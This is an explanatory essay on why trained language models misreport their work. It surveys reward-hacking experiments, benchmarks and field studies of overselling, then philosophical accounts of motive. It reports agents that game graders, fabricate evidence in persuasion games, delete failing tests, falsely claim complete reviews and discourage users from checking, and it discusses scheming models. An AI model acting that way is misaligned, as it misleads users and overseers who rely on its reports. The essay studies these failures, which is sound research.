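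A grader usually has several weaknesses, and it isn't obvious which one training will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that sometimes accept nearly empty or meaningless text as a correct answer to a math problem. They first fine-tuned a small model to produce 14 kinds of such text at different low rates, then trained it with a judge's verdict as the only reward. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model collapsed into near-empty text that the judge accepted. In all 12, the pattern that took over first was the one with the highest product of two rates measured before training: how often the model produced it and how often the judge passed it. The pattern that the judge passed most often took over first in only six of the 12.

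Collapse happened only on hard problems, where the accepted text was often the only attempt in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforced it strongly. The deliberate seeding limits what this shows about ordinary training, because without seeding the model almost never wrote such text, and the control runs didn't collapse within 300 steps. False claims of success probably depend less on seeding, because models already make them fairly often.

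### Learning to overstate and fabricate

Besides the wrong answers, wrong actions and junk text described so far, experiments have tested whether training changes what models say about their work or about the evidence. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. These involved safety rules that applied only in some contexts, an automatic metric that copied text could inflate, an exposed score field, and the model's evaluation of its own answers. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. In the self-evaluation environment, they overstated the correctness of their answers. Ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or improved as the exploits spread, so a developer watching only those scores could have missed the problem.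 The exploits carried over to other tasks to a limited extent.

Models can learn a similar habit even when no one has deliberately built a loophole. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a language model to predict what a website or tool would return, with a judge scoring the predictions. The model can learn to insert praise for its own output, which raises the score without making the predictions more accurate.

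In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen model for 100 steps, rewarding persuasion directly. The models played the prosecutor in games built from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A second model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three exchanges. The reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a juror who started out skeptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and nearly every game contained at least one. The models also fabricated more in two roles that were not part of training, a seller persuading someone to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient.

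The experiment compares the trained models with the same models before training, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of rewarding persuasion from the effects of further training in general. But the pattern of tactics suggests that the reward had an effect. False and misrepresented evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind, and among those that training increased most. Honest tactics such as logical argument also worked, but the reward didn't favor them over fabrication. Another weakness is that the same model played the juror and identified the fabrications, so anything it missed could affect both the reward and the count.

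The models sometimes accepted their own fabrications as true. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true according to the evidence. Later versions accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions did, and the error rate was higher when the question came in the middle of the argument. Meanwhile, the fabrications were becoming more obvious. Rewarding persuasion had therefore made the models fabricate more and detect their fabrications less reliably. Some of the fabrication may still have been deliberate, since the models correctly rejected other claims of their own as false.

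### How often deployed agents misreport

Measurements of finished agents give very different rates. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench from five file-review jobs: planning a team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, and reviewing a billing service, a server configuration and a payments release. The files fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review and gave them no reason to lie. The researchers used a generous test for whether an agent had read a file: its tools' output had to include only one line unique to that file.

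Even so, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in an explicit claim to have reviewed everything, 27.5% in a report that didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% in a report that admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, whatever the agent's intent. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs (the figures are rounded).

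Each job contained planted defects. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they opened every file. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to delegate to helper agents increased the number of files read, but reports on the reviews that were still incomplete were no more honest.

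The rate in ordinary use looks far lower in Zhang (2026), *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organization Transluce. It used a language model to search about 8,600 real coding sessions for *overselling*, which means presenting work as more complete or better checked than the record supports. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test and then said it had converted the tests. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

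Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat and found a rate about twenty times as high. They took one work report from each of several hundred sessions and checked its claims against the record.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review, or undisclosed gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
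| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 SWE-chat reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |

Most of the difference between the two SWE-chat rates probably comes from the different thresholds. Yang and colleagues count a report that gets the number of files wrong or states a guess about the cause of a bug as fact. Neither error would normally count as severe overselling. The threshold can't explain the difference between the two collections in Transluce's study, since Zhang applied the same standard to both. The collections differed in their models, users and projects, and the study doesn't separate the effects of each.

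OverclaimBench's rates are higher partly because its designers chose jobs that agents tend to leave unfinished. They used large collections of files and spread the evidence across them, because simpler versions didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The 80.4% is best understood as how often an agent that has skipped part of a long review hides this in its report. Ordinary sessions contain many short tasks that the agent finishes, so it has no failure to misreport on those tasks.

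None of these rates shows how strongly misreports favor success, because none of the studies counted errors in both directions on equal terms. OverclaimBench puts every run that opened all the files in one category, whatever the report said about coverage, so it wouldn't detect an agent that understated its work. In a separate sample, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, and 69.3% of them overstated the success of the task. But users had challenged every claim in that sample, and they have more reason to challenge a false claim that something works than a false claim that it doesn't. The robot benchmark *CodeActionBench* did count both directions, so it provides better evidence of a bias toward success.

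The trend over time is also hard to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of agents' problems while the overall rate of problems fell. Misreporting may be getting more common, or it may only be declining more slowly than other problems. The study identified problems from developers' objections, so it missed any false report that nobody noticed.

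### What caused the misreports

The field studies compare finished products, whose training differed in many ways that outsiders can't see. Their results fit the selection argument but don't establish that outcome-graded training caused the misreports. Smyth and colleagues say testing the cause was beyond the scope of their work. They do note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

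They offer two possible explanations. One is *specification gaming*, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. If graders couldn't tell a full review from a convincing summary, a report that admitted skipping files may have scored lower than one that claimed to cover everything. The worked example describes this process, which requires graders to have accepted false claims during training.

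The other is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to claim completion would then have behaved exactly like one that had learned to finish the work and report it accurately. They would behave differently only later, on a job long enough that finishing it took much more work than claiming to have finished. In that case the grader may never have passed a false claim, so a more accurate grader wouldn't have prevented the problem. Training would have needed to include jobs that the model was likely to leave unfinished.

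Failures can also become more convincing simply because an agent gets better at its task. Li and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned a robot controller using only successes that a simulator had verified, so a judge's mistakes could not have influenced the tuning. The controller's success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. In one remaining kind of failure, the object hovered instead of resting in the tray. A judge accepted 31.1% of these failures before the tuning and 50.0% after it, because more of them now hung below the tray's rim, where the judge had trouble telling them from successes. Greater skill may also explain some of the convincing failures of today's language models, such as unfinished work that looks finished. It less easily explains why an agent would claim to have read a file it never opened.

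## The view that the bias belongs to the training process

People who hold this view accept that when models misreport their work, they tend to overstate their success, but deny that they do so because of anything they want. On this view, when Claude Opus 4.5 told Greenblatt about its "additive approach", it was writing the kind of sentence that had tended to go with high scores in training, and it didn't care what he believed.

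The wrong-drawer experiment supports this view for a robot arm, but a language model is a harder case. Anyone who holds the view needs a reason to think that a bias toward looking successful can arise without a motive even in a system capable of having one.

### Reasons that no one has

Many ground-nesting birds drag a wing as if it were broken when a predator approaches the nest. The predator chases what looks like an easy meal, and the bird leads it away from the chicks. In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1983) spelled out the reasoning a bird would need to deceive the predator deliberately. It would have to expect the predator to find the chicks, know that the predator would chase an adult bird it thought it could catch, and work out that an injured bird would look catchable. Dennett considered this extremely unlikely. He thought it more realistic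 that the bird sees a predator and feels a "tremendous urge to do that silly broken-wing dance".

The display still exists because it fools predators. Birds that performed it lost fewer chicks, so the behavior spread. Dennett calls this kind of reason a *free-floating rationale*, meaning one that explains why a behavior exists even though neither the animal nor anything else ever had it in mind. We can also use such a rationale to make predictions. For example, if moths have eyespots on their wings because the spots deceive birds, moths shouldn't have them in places where their only predators are bats.

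Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, accepts almost all of this but objects to the term, which he thinks turns an observer's idea into a thing. In his view, the world contains a pattern of interaction between bird, chicks and predator, and the rationale is our concept for that pattern. Dennett answers that rationales are no more mysterious than centers of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists. The dispute matters less for a model in training, where the pattern is the covariance in the Price equation between making false claims and being reinforced, which researchers can measure.

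However, a free-floating rationale doesn't show that the bird has no goal, because the display would have spread for the same reason even if birds understood it. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) argues that we are justified in crediting an animal with beliefs and desires only if they explain its behavior, and that we can't interpret a single episode without seeing how the animal responds to a whole class of situations. For example, a bird that wants to lead a fox away should change its route if the fox turns back toward the nest. Likewise, one misleading report about a program can't show whether the reason for it was the model's own.

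### Bad science without cheating

Scientists are a better comparison than birds because they clearly can deceive on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that rewarding publication spreads poor research methods even if no scientist ever tries to deceive anyone. Labs that publish more place more students in jobs, the students take their labs' methods with them, and the methods that produce the most papers become normal.

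They tested the logic of this with a simulated community of 100 labs. Each lab has a *power* $W$, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and an *effort* $e$ between 1 and 100, which stands for rigor. Its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is false is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)\,e}$$

so rigorous labs have fewer false positives. But rigor takes time. In each round, a lab starts a new study with probability

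$$h(e) = 1 - 0.2\,\log_{10} e$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive. Leaving aside replications, a lab therefore publishes an average of $h(e)\,(0.1\,W + 0.9\,\alpha)$ papers per round. With power at 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Effort | Studies per round | Papers per round | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
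| 75 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 88% |

The least rigorous lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most rigorous one in the table. After each round, one lab closes and a new one opens. To choose the new lab's parent, the simulation picks ten labs at random and takes the one that has earned the most credit for its publications. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes. No lab cheats or changes its own methods to get ahead.

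All the labs started with an effort of 75. When power stayed constant, average effort fell to a low level over a million rounds, and the share of false findings rose to a high level. When effort stayed constant and power could change, labs ended up with methods that confirmed every hypothesis they tested. Adding replication slowed the decline in methods but didn't stop it, even though the original lab lost 100 times as much credit for a failed replication as it gained for a new finding.

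A journal that publishes false positives plays the same role here as a grader with a high false pass rate, and the result occurs even when the labs are honest. Smaldino and McElreath also present evidence from real science. Across 44 reviews of the social and behavioral sciences published between 1960 and 2011, studies had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over time despite well-known papers urging researchers to do better. Common misunderstandings of statistics also seem to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that would hurt a career are much rarer. This pattern looks a lot like that of a model whose mistakes mostly favor success.

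Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that some researchers may cut corners strategically and that the evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their simulation shows that a community can develop a one-sided error without a motive, but it doesn't show whether real scientists or real models have one.

Even sincere overconfidence can arise this way. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated scientists whose theories were small neural networks, each fitted to the data its scientist had collected. The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the available data, but Louis and Dubova could also check it against the true structure of the simulated world. The scientists consistently overestimated their theories, even though nothing in the networks corresponds to a wish to think well of one's own work. They overestimated them more when they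 preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful, and adjusting whom they learned from to maximize apparent success made their actual performance worse.

If the bias comes from what gets rewarded, changing the available options should remove it without changing anyone's character. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart, 2020) describes a similar model in which labs can also invest in theory. This takes resources but lets them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. High effort then evolves again, and false positives fall to a technical minimum even without replication.

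### What reward does to a model

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that a system trained on reward will not necessarily want reward. In the training rule, reward only sets the size and direction of an update. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, which may not have involved any thought of reward. If a household robot is rewarded for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognized the trash, located the bin and moved the arm. A thought about reward becomes more influential only if it was already helping to produce the action.

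Similarly, the brain's reward system shapes what people like, but someone who knows that a drug would strongly activate that system may avoid the drug for that reason.

Greenblatt's models may have learned to favor success without considering what anyone would believe. He found them very reluctant to test a whole program from end to end, and they preferred narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. He guesses that failing tests were associated with low reward in training, so the models learned to avoid situations where a test might fail. A model with this habit would miss its own mistakes and report success more often than it should.

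Turner's argument shows that being trained on reward isn't enough to make a model want reward, but he doesn't claim that a model can't come to want it. The argument also doesn't rule out a goal of looking successful, since pursuing that goal might have led to high scores. Language models have read a great deal about how developers train and grade them, so unlike the robot, they could have thoughts about the grader early in training, which an update could then strengthen.

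An employee of an AI company applies a similar idea to Greenblatt's evidence in a reply to Redwood Research's essay. He accepts that models play up their successes, leave out failures and sometimes lie outright about what they did. But he thinks they are following simple learned heuristics rather than being strategic or persistent about it. As far as he can tell, they don't do several things that models this capable might have done, such as working out how training operates and tailoring their behavior to it in unfamiliar settings, or planning to subvert oversight. He adds that they generally admit mistakes when asked directly.

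Opus 4.5's behavior fits this description. When Greenblatt asked, it immediately admitted that it hadn't converted the program. If it had been trying to convince him that the work was done, it would probably have kept trying. Models' excuses also look like stock phrases. Greenblatt's models cited time constraints that didn't exist. Another commenter says that several times a week Claude Opus 4.6 breaks a test and calls it a "pre-existing failure", almost always without having checked whether the test failed before.

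Other observations are harder to explain with simple heuristics. Greenblatt tried to stop his models from quitting early by requiring them to go through a checklist, but he had to keep closing loopholes. One version let the model exit only after it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task, and the model sometimes said so falsely. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model often made excuses, but it responded readily to even a hint from a human user. Reaching the same end by different routes is usually a sign of a goal. It could also come from a large collection of separate habits, and Greenblatt suspects that a jumble of motivations that did well in training drives much of the behavior.

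The employee's claim also has known exceptions. He acknowledges that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, occasionally took steps to conceal mistakes, though he doubts that the final version does this. Another participant cites a case from Anthropic's own documentation in which Mythos Preview had never started a subtask. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it further. A habit of cheerful reporting does not easily explain why the model would discourage the user from checking. But Anthropic drew such cases from various versions of the model, so this one may not reflect the released version.

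*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models cheat on tasks, proposes a test of where the explanation lies. Its author bets that four to ten people with a representative 10% or 20% of the training tasks could probably work out within a month or two why models misbehave. They would read the code that computes the rewards and the models' reasoning during training, and wouldn't need a breakthrough in understanding models' internals. The author also notes that some users say models lie to them constantly, while others hardly ever see it. Habits tied to particular kinds of training tasks would explain this, because users differ in which of those tasks their work resembles.

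### What selection explains

The comparison with birds and labs assumes that training is a kind of selection, but philosophers disagree about what selection can explain. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can, which depends on the child's lessons and practice. Sober argues that natural selection similarly explains why a population consists of animals with a certain trait, while each animal's genes and development explain why that animal has it.

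If training were like this, the bias would lie only in which outputs got through, and its source would not be in the model, just as an admission rule is not inside the child it admits. Some parts of AI development do work this way. A company may train several versions of a model and release the one with the best scores, or a service may have a model make several attempts and show the user only the one a judge prefers. Neither process changes the models or attempts it chooses among.

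Karen Neander replied in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) that Sober's account leaves out the cumulative effect of selection. Complex traits such as eyes arise in many steps. Once selection has spread an early version of the eye, many more animals have it, so the next improvement has many more chances to appear. Selection therefore helps explain why the later version arose, as well as why it spread.

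The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a false report is most convincing when it lists the changed files, mentions passing tests and leaves out the skipped part. Suppose also that each feature at first appears independently in 10% of false reports. Only one false report in a thousand then has all three, so a group of eight false reports has less than a 1% chance of including one. If each feature also helps a report pass on its own, training will make all three more common, even before any report combines them. Once each appears in half of false reports, one in eight has all three, and a group of eight has about a 66% chance of including one.

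Training updates a single network, changing the same parameters that produced its earlier attempts, and its later attempts come from the changed parameters. Natural selection differs, because an animal's eyes don't improve when its rivals die. A defender of Sober could therefore accept Neander's point and still say that no individual animal owes its eyes to selection, but that defense doesn't apply to training. Training is closer to Neander's picture than to Sober's, and closer still to a school that teaches its pupils after each test.

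*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment suggesting that training can instill a fault that none of the accepted outputs contain. Researchers had a model solve Python problems and told it that it could write special cases to get past incorrect tests. They then removed every solution that did so, checked much of the remaining data by hand, and trained a model on that data with the permission removed. The trained model still wrote such special cases far more often than before. It had apparently learned the tendency from the reasoning behind the good solutions.

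Training therefore leaves the bias in the model's parameters, so the bias persists in ordinary use, where there may be no grader. Only a weaker form of the view is defensible, namely that the model has the bias but the reason for it belongs to the training process.

### Learning within one lifetime

The philosopher Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) contains the main objection to this weaker form. Dretske asked when the reason for a behavior is the animal's own reason, and thought this depends on how the animal came to behave that way.

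His account separates two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets an event off, while a *structuring cause* explains why that trigger has that effect. When someone presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The structuring cause is the electrician's earlier wiring of the house, which explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light.

Some moths have ears that pick up the calls of hunting bats, and the signal from the ears makes the moth dive. The moth's genes connected the signal to the dive. The same signal indicated bats to the moth's ancestors and helped them survive, but what it indicates to this moth had no part in building the connection. It would have the same reflex if it had developed in a place without bats. Avoiding bats is the reason such moths exist, but Dretske denies that it is this moth's own reason for diving, and so far Dennett agrees with him.

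In learning, by contrast, what an internal state indicates can help explain why the state controls behavior, which is what Dretske requires for a reason to be the animal's own. Suppose a young bird gets sick from eating a poisonous monarch butterfly and afterwards avoids butterflies that look like it. The bird could already see the butterfly's markings, so it already had the internal state $C$. Through learning, $C$ came to control whether the bird eats *because* it indicated the kind of butterfly that had made the bird sick.

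Training a network looks much more like the bird's case than the moth's. The user's request and the record of work so far trigger the report, while the updates made during training are the structuring cause, because they connected the model's internal states to what it writes. Suppose some internal state was active when a false claim of success would pass and inactive when the grader would catch it. Training would tend to connect that state to making the claim because of what the state indicated. By Dretske's standard, the model would then have a reason of its own, even though reward was only a cause of its habits, since getting sick was also only a cause of the bird's habit.

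The model's habits could also be narrow and still reflect reasons of its own. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can act for its own reasons even if it can use them only in particular contexts and lacks the general concepts needed to reason freely. It must be possible for those reasons to be mistaken, and they must work together with the animal's other reasons. A tendency that appears only on long programming tasks could meet those conditions.

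### What the model's reason would be

One reply to Dretske's objection is that most models stop learning when training ends. Every conversation starts from the same fixed parameters, so training might be more like a conversation's ancestry than its past, and the model's habits more like the moth's reflex. But Dretske excludes the moth because its genes build the reflex regardless of what its own states indicate. A conversation runs on a copy of the parameters that training adjusted, so the copied connections are there for the same reason as the originals.

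Another reply compares a model to a thermostat. A thermostat turns on the heat because a part inside it indicates the temperature, but an engineer chose that part for the job, so the reason for turning on the heat belongs to the engineer rather than the thermostat. The comparison is weak because nobody chose the connections inside a language model. Developers chose the tasks and the grader, often without knowing that the grader accepted false claims.

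A better reply is that training can assign credit at random. Dretske's account requires a state to gain control of behavior because of what it indicates, but a state can also gain influence because it happened to be active in a few attempts that scored well. A habit formed this way has no reason behind it, whether the model's or anyone else's. But such accidents should produce errors toward failure as well as toward success, so they can't explain a consistent lean toward success unless they tend to start from such a lean.

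Dretske's account of desire gives the view stronger support. In his account, an animal acts for a reason only if it has both a desire and a state that indicates how things are. Basic desires are internal states that make certain outcomes rewarding, as hunger makes food rewarding. A language model doesn't obviously have such states. Separate software computes the score and the update, and training works whether or not anything in the model makes passing a test rewarding to it. So a model could learn states that work like beliefs while the only thing resembling a desire for success is in the training software. This argument would fail for a model that had developed an internal stand-in for the score and used it to choose its actions.

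The reply most relevant to deception is that training connects a false claim to whatever internal state best predicts that the claim will be rewarded. That could be a state indicating that the work has failed and the reader can't tell. But it could also be one indicating only that the task is long and has no test at the end, if false claims tended to pass on such tasks. As long as the two conditions occur together in training, rewards don't favor the first state over the second.

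Under some grading schemes, a model gains nothing by distinguishing failures that are easy to check from failures that are hard to check. Suppose half of a model's failures are of each kind, and false claims of success pass 60% of the time on the hard ones and never on the easy ones. A claim that passes scores 1, and one that is caught scores 0. If honest failure reports also score 0, a model that always claims success averages 0.3 on its failures, and so does a model that claims success only when the failure is hard to check. If honest reports score 0.2, the first model still averages 0.3, but the second averages 0.4. Training rewards a model for distinguishing the two kinds of failure only if a detected false claim scores worse than an honest report. Even then, the model may be able to distinguish them by features of the task, without representing what the grader believes.

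*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes how a model could learn not to admit failure on long tasks. Many training tasks have no user to report to, so a model that says it is stuck gets no reward. Developers can add tasks that reward it for admitting this, such as a request to fix a program that doesn't exist, but the model discovers almost immediately that such a task is impossible. If training includes no tasks that prove impossible only after a lot of work, the model can learn that admitting failure is never rewarded once it has worked for long enough. Even if it was at first as honest on long tasks as it had learned to be on short ones, it would lose that honesty as training went on. The author has no direct evidence about how companies simulate users and presents this account as a guess.

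Greenblatt's observations partly support a rule of this kind. Opus 4.5 often declared its work finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could take in. Opus 4.6, which has a limit five times as high, tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Both models were most likely to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check automatically. But a state that indicated only a long, untestable task wouldn't explain why the models treated a human's hint differently from an AI reviewer's objection. That difference would require at least one more habit, which depends on who made the comment.

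If the state indicates only that much, then by Dretske's standard the model may have its own reason for claiming success, but that reason does not involve deceiving anyone. A model with this reason would claim success at the end of a long, untestable task even when it knew the reader was about to check every file.

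## The view that the bias is the model's own motivation

People who hold this view think a model misreports its work because it wants something, such as to look successful or score well. They can accept that selection produced the bias. Evolution produced human hunger, and a hungry person's desire to eat is still their own. They have more difficulty showing that calling the bias a motive does more than redescribe it. How they try to show this depends on what they think a motive is.

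### Motives as predictions

In what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, we treat something as rational, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. *Interpretationists* think that having beliefs and desires is just being predictable in this way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, contrast people with apples, since we can hardly explain what people do without mentioning what they think and want, but we can explain everything an apple does without mentioning such things. On this account, a system has a desire if its behavior as a whole shows the right patterns, whether or not any particular part of it corresponds to that desire.

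Goldstein and Lederman applied the idea to chatbots in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). They define a system as having certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026).

If Greenblatt's models want to look as though they did well, a tendency he calls *apparent-success-seeking*, we would expect them to leave unfinished work out of their reports, be reluctant to run tests that might fail, make false statements where a checklist demands them, and make excuses when a reviewer objects. A defender of the training-process view may need a separate habit to explain each of these behaviors. If the single desire predicts them as well as the separate habits do, an interpretationist will say that the model has the desire.

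The danger is that a loose enough story about desires fits anything. Smolin and Wilder had the same problem with beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, offers of a bet, and decisions with stated costs for each kind of mistake. They then inferred a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 from a model's answers to some of the questions, and used it to predict the answers to the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, the prediction was

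$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each question. If the link between $z$ and the answers could take any shape, one number could encode any behavior at all. The formula prevents this by requiring that a stronger belief always make "yes" more likely.

Even with this restriction, the predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the areas and tested it on the third. Predictions for weaker models were much worse.

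This makes it reasonable to talk about what capable models believe, at least in simple decisions. It doesn't show what they want, because many of the prompts told the models what to aim for. A comparable experiment for apparent-success-seeking would estimate its strength from one kind of behavior, such as how a model words its reports, and use that estimate to predict another, such as which tests it runs.

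### Goals from a history of learning

Other philosophers think that whether a system has a goal depends on how its behavior came about. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that having a goal takes more than having a function. The heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so, but the heart has no goals.

Dretske requires that learning connect an internal state to a behavior because of what the state indicates. Butlin thinks this requirement is too easy to meet. AlexNet, an early image classifier, meets it. Some of its internal patterns tend to occur when it processes pictures of pandas, and training connected them to the label "panda" for that reason. Yet AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. During training it received the right label for each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next.

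A reinforcement learning system gets a score instead of the right answer, and its actions change the situation it faces next, so it can learn to do things that bring reward only later. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. In these games, a move that earns no points may still be necessary for scoring later. He proposes that a system has goals if it learned to produce its outputs *because* they contribute to reward over a whole episode of interaction.

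Butlin denies that models trained only to predict text have goals, since their guesses in training don't affect the text they see next. In outcome-graded training, by contrast, a coding agent that edits a file changes what it will find there later, and a good final score reinforces the edit along with everything else the agent did. Butlin accepts that training methods about this simple can give a system goals. He also thinks a system keeps its goals when training stops, because its outputs still have the same history.

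By this standard, a coding agent has goals, and leaving a program using its old functions so that the old tests pass could be a means to one of them. The closing report is a harder case, because the only things in the task that depend on it are the score and the report's own later words. Butlin excludes systems that only learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face. If a model had learned only which closing words score best, its reporting would look a lot like this kind of learning.

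His notion of a goal also requires less than the motive people are arguing about. He says it isn't meant to capture what it means for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behavior differs from habit. The robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer would probably have a goal in his sense, but few people would say it was trying to fool anyone.

### What a false report is for

Biologists have had to define deception for animals that may have no intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that come. The usual definitions require a misleading signal that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, reject the requirements of benefit and harm, partly because people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes harm the liar. In their account, something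 is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep them from learning something, and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists.

This account distinguishes deception from error. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the others. But alarm calls exist because they have often carried accurate information about predators, so this false one is a mistake. The account also covers deceivers that send no signal, which is one reason the philosopher Krstić considers it the best available theory of deception. A model that does not report unfinished work could therefore be deceptive.

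Whether a false report counts as deception depends on why training kept that kind of report, so the same sentence could be an error from one model and deception from another. At the start of the worked example, the grader accepts true successes in 9.5% of attempts and false claims in 3%, so only 24% of the success claims it accepts are false. A general habit of claiming success would be like the alarm call, because it would have spread mainly through true claims. But on the impossible tasks, every accepted claim is false, so a habit specific to those tasks would have spread only because the grader was wrong. If the grader was a judge who believed the report, the habit's function is to mislead.

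A defender of the motivation view can use this to argue that some deception is the model's own even without represented intent. But it doesn't establish a motive. For example, a female *Photuris* firefly's flash has the function of misleading males whether she wants to mislead them or only wants a meal.

### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to work out which motivations training would favor. Their basic unit is a *cognitive pattern*, a computation in the model that affects what it does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it. They suggest measuring this as

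$$\text{influence} = D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{without}} \,\|\, \pi\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probabilities for its possible actions, $\pi_{\text{without}}$ is what they would be if someone removed the pattern, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A *motivation*, or X-seeker, is a pattern that favors whichever actions it "believes" will lead to X. This is meant as a way of predicting behavior, with no claim that anything inside the model looks like a belief or a motive.

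The next step is to draw what a pattern's actions lead to. For a coding agent scored by tests and a judge, the graph is roughly

$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests passed, judge's score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence after release} \to \text{later consequences}$$

Reward leads to influence because training strengthens the patterns behind high-scoring actions. To predict how well a pattern will do, we work out which actions it would favor in training, then follow the arrows on the graph to see how much influence it would gain from them. If the pattern is competent at pursuing some X, we can often skip working out its actions and just look at where X is on the graph.

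Suppose a task has ten tests worth a point each, and two of them are wrong, so that only code written to trick them will pass. The judge gives 3 points to a frank report and 5 to a polished one that hides the trick. A model that wants to write correct code and report it honestly earns 8 + 3 = 11 points. Three very different kinds of model earn 15:

- A *reward-seeker* passes all ten tests and polishes the report because that gets the highest score.
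- A *schemer* does the same because it wants something further along the graph, such as power in the long run, and needs to keep its influence to get it.
- A model with a bundle of narrow drives does it because it has one drive to pass every test it sees and another to make every report sound good.

Training reinforces a reward-seeker, a schemer and a model with a bundle of drives equally, as long as they behave identically. They respond differently to what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even knowing that the developers may then refuse to release it. A schemer would probably decline, to avoid being found out. The response of a model with a bundle of drives depends on which drives the offer triggers. The test works only if the model believes the offer, though,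 and it has little reason to trust people who could stop the experiment and retrain it.

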